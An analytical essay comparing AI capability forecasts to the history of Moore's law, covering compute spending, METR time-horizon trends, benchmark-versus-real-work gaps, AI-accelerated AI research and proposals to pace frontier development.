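Better chips explain less than half of the growth in computing power. According to Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff*, an essay on what happens to AI if Moore's law ends, the speed of a graphics processor doubles roughly every two years, or half a doubling a year. The computing power sold grows by 1.3 doublings a year, so about 60 per cent of the growth must come from selling more chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips show a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that their total computing power doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, so the average chip was only 1.2 times as powerful.

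Six companies planned to spend $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, which is twice what they spent in 2025 and about 0.6 per cent of world output. If this spending doubled every year while the world economy grew by 5 per cent a year, it would pass 10 per cent of world output in about 2031. Moore made the same kind of calculation for chip sales in 1995, and chip sales were still below 1 per cent of world output in 2024.

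If spending stopped growing, further growth would come only from improvement in chips. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, take seven and a half years at the current rate of one every nine months, but would take twenty years at one every two years. Growth could slow this way well before anyone reaches a physical limit.

The largest training runs face an earlier limit. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is twice the growth factor for chip sales, so the largest run's share of new chips doubles each year. If the largest run used 1 per cent of one year's new computing power, its successor less than seven years later would need all of that year's supply. The share cannot exceed 100 per cent. Moore's argument about better packing relied on the same kind of limit, because wasted space cannot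 fall below zero.

Demand does not currently seem to be the limit. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### Obstacles that developers got around

By 2021, defenders of computing trends were using the chip record to argue that AI would keep improving too. They accepted that Moore's law would end one day, but argued that after so many false alarms, people should not believe a new alarm unless the reasons for it were better than the old ones. This demand is fair, although the number of past false alarms adds little support for it.

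Constantin's essay gives a good example of an obstacle in AI, slow memory. A chip that trains a model has to keep fetching data from separate memory chips. Over twenty years, processor speed had grown 90,000-fold, but the rate at which memory could deliver data had grown only 30-fold. Constantin calculated that if memory continued at its old pace and became the bottleneck, the computing power of a training run could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, and "GPT-5" might not arrive until 2040. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time.

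By 2026 OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 models. Product names are a poor measure of progress, but training runs that grow fivefold a year triple in about eight months. Constantin had presented the memory limit as one scenario and named ways around it, such as stacking memory chips for a wider connection and writing training software that fetches data less often. The calculation was sound for the memory and software Constantin assumed, just as Hoeneisen and Mead's minimum transistor size was sound for a flat transistor.

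Trend lines have also done fairly well against informed judgement. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast time horizons for the end of the year. As Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains, the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because growth seemed to have sped up. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from 5 for its predecessor, and she thought her forecast much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from a different set of tasks. The old line was too low, but not by much, and Cotra's second thoughts seem to have been less accurate than her first. (The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.)

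A total can also keep growing after one cause of its growth ends. Transistor counts kept rising after the gains from clever packing ran out. Similarly, the total computing power sold for AI could keep rising for a while even if individual chips stopped improving, but only as long as buyers could pay for more of them.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The largest change in how AI models improve came around 2024. Until then, developers got most gains from larger training runs that taught models to predict text. They then put far more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models reason much longer before answering. According to *METR Time Horizons*, growth in time horizons rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year.

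This resembles the changes of mechanism that kept Moore's law going, since a new technique took over part of the work when an older one was becoming expensive. But part of the gain may be temporary. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1 per cent of the computing power used in training and reaches 50 per cent two years later, while the total grows fivefold a year. The computing power for reinforcement learning then grows 35-fold a year. Once its share stops rising, that computing power can grow only fivefold a year. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

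The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when growth was still tenfold a year, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, scoring above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

Of the changes in chipmaking, the move to several cores may be the closest comparison to reinforcement learning in AI. Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide, and reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method drove the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to questions such as which research direction to pursue, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

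METR tested this kind of judgement in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The cost of such a weakness can be calculated in the same way as for cores. If AI does a share v of a job s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

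1 / ((1 − v) + v/s)

If AI does 80 per cent of the work 10 times as fast as people did, the whole job gets done 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the overall speedup could not exceed 5 times, because people would still have to do the remaining 20 per cent at the old speed.

The comparison with cores is too pessimistic in one respect, because models have improved at judgement, whereas extra cores do not speed up the steps that a program has to carry out in order. In November, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests. A year earlier, it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Reinforcement learning on checkable problems may have helped indirectly, or developers may have found other ways to train judgement. METR has too few tasks of this kind to say yet how fast models are improving at them.

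### Clock speed as the other precedent

Sceptics can use the chip record too. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that AI scaling laws are observed regularities, like Moore's law, and might not last. Clock speeds levelled off while transistor counts kept rising, so anyone who uses Moore's law to support a trend in AI has to explain why that trend should behave like transistor counts and not like clock speeds.

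For chips, engineers could have answered that question with the formula for leakage current. No such formula exists for the length of tasks that AI can complete. The best-known scaling law relates computing power to a model's error in predicting text. By Constantin's account, ten times as much computing power lowers this error by about 11 per cent. Halving the error would therefore take almost a millionfold increase, or about fifteen years if computing power doubles every nine months. But time horizons have doubled about fifteen times since 2019, so a law about prediction error gives little idea of what models will be able to do. *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, similarly argues that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word and not which new abilities it will acquire.

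Without a formula, nobody can show that an obstacle in AI is unavoidable or that developers will get around it. Forecasters on either side should be less confident than an engineer could have been about transistor leakage in 2004.

Forecasts from short records are more uncertain, and Farmer and Lafond's model shows roughly how much. The record of AI chip sales covers about three and a half years of growth. Suppose the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural log units, or a factor of about 1.65, which is plausible for a series that grew sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in later ones. Growth of 2.5-fold a year for five years gives a central forecast of about 98 times present sales. The typical error is a factor of 5.7, so sales could easily be anywhere from 17 to 560 times as large as now. With twenty years of data and the same shocks, the typical error would be a factor of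 3.5.

These lines also have a selection problem like the one for Moore's law, because people noticed them for rising steeply. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople kept reposting METR's chart.

### Why a task length is not a transistor count

Counting the transistors on a chip twice should give the same number, and 20 billion is twice as many as 10 billion. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale, so claims that it is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" have no clear meaning. Each benchmark measures something related to capability but not identical to it.

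The choice of scale can greatly change how progress looks. Under the formula for time horizons, a model with a 1-hour horizon succeeds on 9 per cent of ten-hour tasks. The success rate rises to 50 per cent at a horizon of 10 hours, 91 per cent at 100 hours and 99 per cent at 1,000 hours. A chart of these models' horizons shows steady exponential growth, while a chart of their success rates shows progress speeding up and then levelling off.

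This objection applies to any claim about how fast general capability is growing, but the time horizon itself can still be forecast because human hours are a definite unit. The forecast is useful only if success on METR's tasks correlates with success at work people care about. After the first version appeared, Marcus warned in *The latest AI scaling graph* that an intriguing graph need not mean very much.

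By late 2026 there was some direct evidence from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which examined how the company's own researchers use agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the main finding, that agents complete 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By the simple formula, that corresponds to a horizon of about 2.4 hours, roughly one-eleventh of METR's 27. The models may have differed, but a gap that large is about a year of progress at the current rate.

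*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger gap if agents have to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are then 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts those figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed. METR chooses its tasks carefully, but an employee may give an agent a confused request or an idea that cannot work. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum. Impossible tasks matter a great deal at 80 per cent success, as the table shows for a model whose horizon on possible tasks is 27 hours.

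| Share of impossible tasks | Longest tasks completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.75 hours |
| 10% | 3.4 hours |
| 15% | 1.7 hours |
| 19% | 20 minutes |

If 20 per cent of tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80 per cent success on tasks of any length. Impossible tasks could therefore explain most of Naam's gap, but they explain much less of the gap at 50 per cent. Even if 19 per cent of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents that completed 46 per cent of all tasks would have a horizon of about 3.7 hours on the possible ones, only a seventh of 27 hours.

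Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar result using a different test. Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

If the gap between benchmarks and real work is a constant factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would follow the same trend a year and a half later. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If so, the forecast's doubling time would be too short for real work. Four months of data from one company cannot settle this, and Naam's extrapolations add further error by converting scores on Epoch's index into horizons. But tracking the gap over time is the right approach, because a steady benchmark trend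 cannot show whether the gap is constant.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Trend lines in AI could also bend upwards. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it.

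*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop between AI models and research into three steps. Better models do more research work, more work leads to more effective research, and more effective research produces better models. Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on all three steps together. In a toy example, each round of improvement leads to another that is r times as large. If r is 0.8, the improvements fade, and all the later rounds together add four times as much as the first. If r is 1.2, each round is larger than the last, and growth is faster than any straight line on a logarithmic chart.

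The second step is the most likely to hold r down, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and the supply of it doubles only about every nine months. Davidson thinks the speed-up so far rules out the strictest versions of this limit, but a shortage of computing power could still slow the loop later. Chipmakers had a similar loop, since engineers design each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous one, yet Moore's law still slowed. The loop in AI may be stronger, because a model can do some of the researcher's thinking, while a faster computer only carries out the designer's instructions sooner.

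### Targets without a roadmap

AI companies have no counterpart to the ITRS, the chip industry's shared roadmap, and they probably have less need for one. Roadmaps helped chipmakers because many separate suppliers had to be ready at the same time. An AI company can change its training method without waiting for anyone else. AI companies do depend on suppliers for chips, memory and electricity, but they partly make up for the lack of a roadmap by publishing their spending plans, which give those suppliers a reason to expand.

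Competition also pushes companies to keep up, as it did with DRAM. Some have set public deadlines. The September part of OpenAI's series *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

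Companies might also treat METR's chart as a target. According to Transformer, the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI rapidly taking over AI research, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A company that wants to look competitive has a reason to train its models on tasks similar to METR's. The line would then keep rising while other abilities fell behind, much as the roadmaps kept chip features shrinking on schedule while clock speeds stalled. This effect would be hard to separate from ordinary progress, because companies also have commercial reasons to train models for software work.

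AI companies share much less about their obstacles than chipmakers did. Outsiders could see from the red cells in the ITRS where progress might stop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is understandable, but the redactions leave the public with little except the trend line to go on. Even with the red cells, chip engineers did not firmly predict that clock speeds would stop rising.

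### Slowing down on purpose

Moore's law slowed because of technical problems and costs, but some people in AI want to slow progress deliberately. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

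The wait could noticeably slow the trend. Suppose a much stronger model arrives every six months, each generation still brings the same improvement, and the whole wait is added to the time before the next model. A 60-day wait would then raise the doubling time from 3.6 months to about 4.8 and cut growth from tenfold a year to about 5.7-fold. A 90-day wait would raise the doubling time to about 5.4 months and cut growth to about 4.7-fold a year. The effect would be smaller if companies used the wait to prepare the next training run without the new model's help.

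A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, so chipmakers seldom chose to. A law that binds every company removes that problem, but it also revives Flamm's worry that companies that agree on a common pace might choose a slow one to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

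The history of chips gives almost no guidance on how likely governments are to pass a law that slows AI progress, because governments wanted chips to progress faster and paid for some of the chip roadmaps. A forecaster who extends an AI trend line therefore assumes that governments will not slow that progress, and has to judge this assumption from politics.

### When the tasks run out

The title of METR's November report also calls capabilities "harder to measure". One reason is that the available tests become too easy. In January, METR already had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. Once a model completes almost every task, its horizon could be slightly longer than the hardest task or many times longer, and the curve cannot show which.

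Adding longer tasks solves this only for a while, because someone has to find out how long people take to do them. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would go from 27 hours to 2,000, a full working year, in less than two years. If METR then asked a person to do one of these tasks, horizons would double more than three times before that person finished. Faisal notes that the human times in the new set of tasks are already mostly estimates. The trend would then depend more and more on someone's opinion of how long a task should take.

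Tasks that require judgement are harder still. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that they are difficult to study "and especially to quantify". These tasks may also determine how much of AI research a model can take over.

METR therefore has to keep changing what it measures, and the time horizon could come to mean several different quantities, as Moore's law did. METR has been more open about its changes than Moore was, and in January it published the doubling times for its old and new tasks side by side. Forecasters can guard against this confusion by stating the set of tasks, the required success rate and the source of the human times. If METR later replaces the tasks, someone can run the older models on the new set and check whether the slope has changed.
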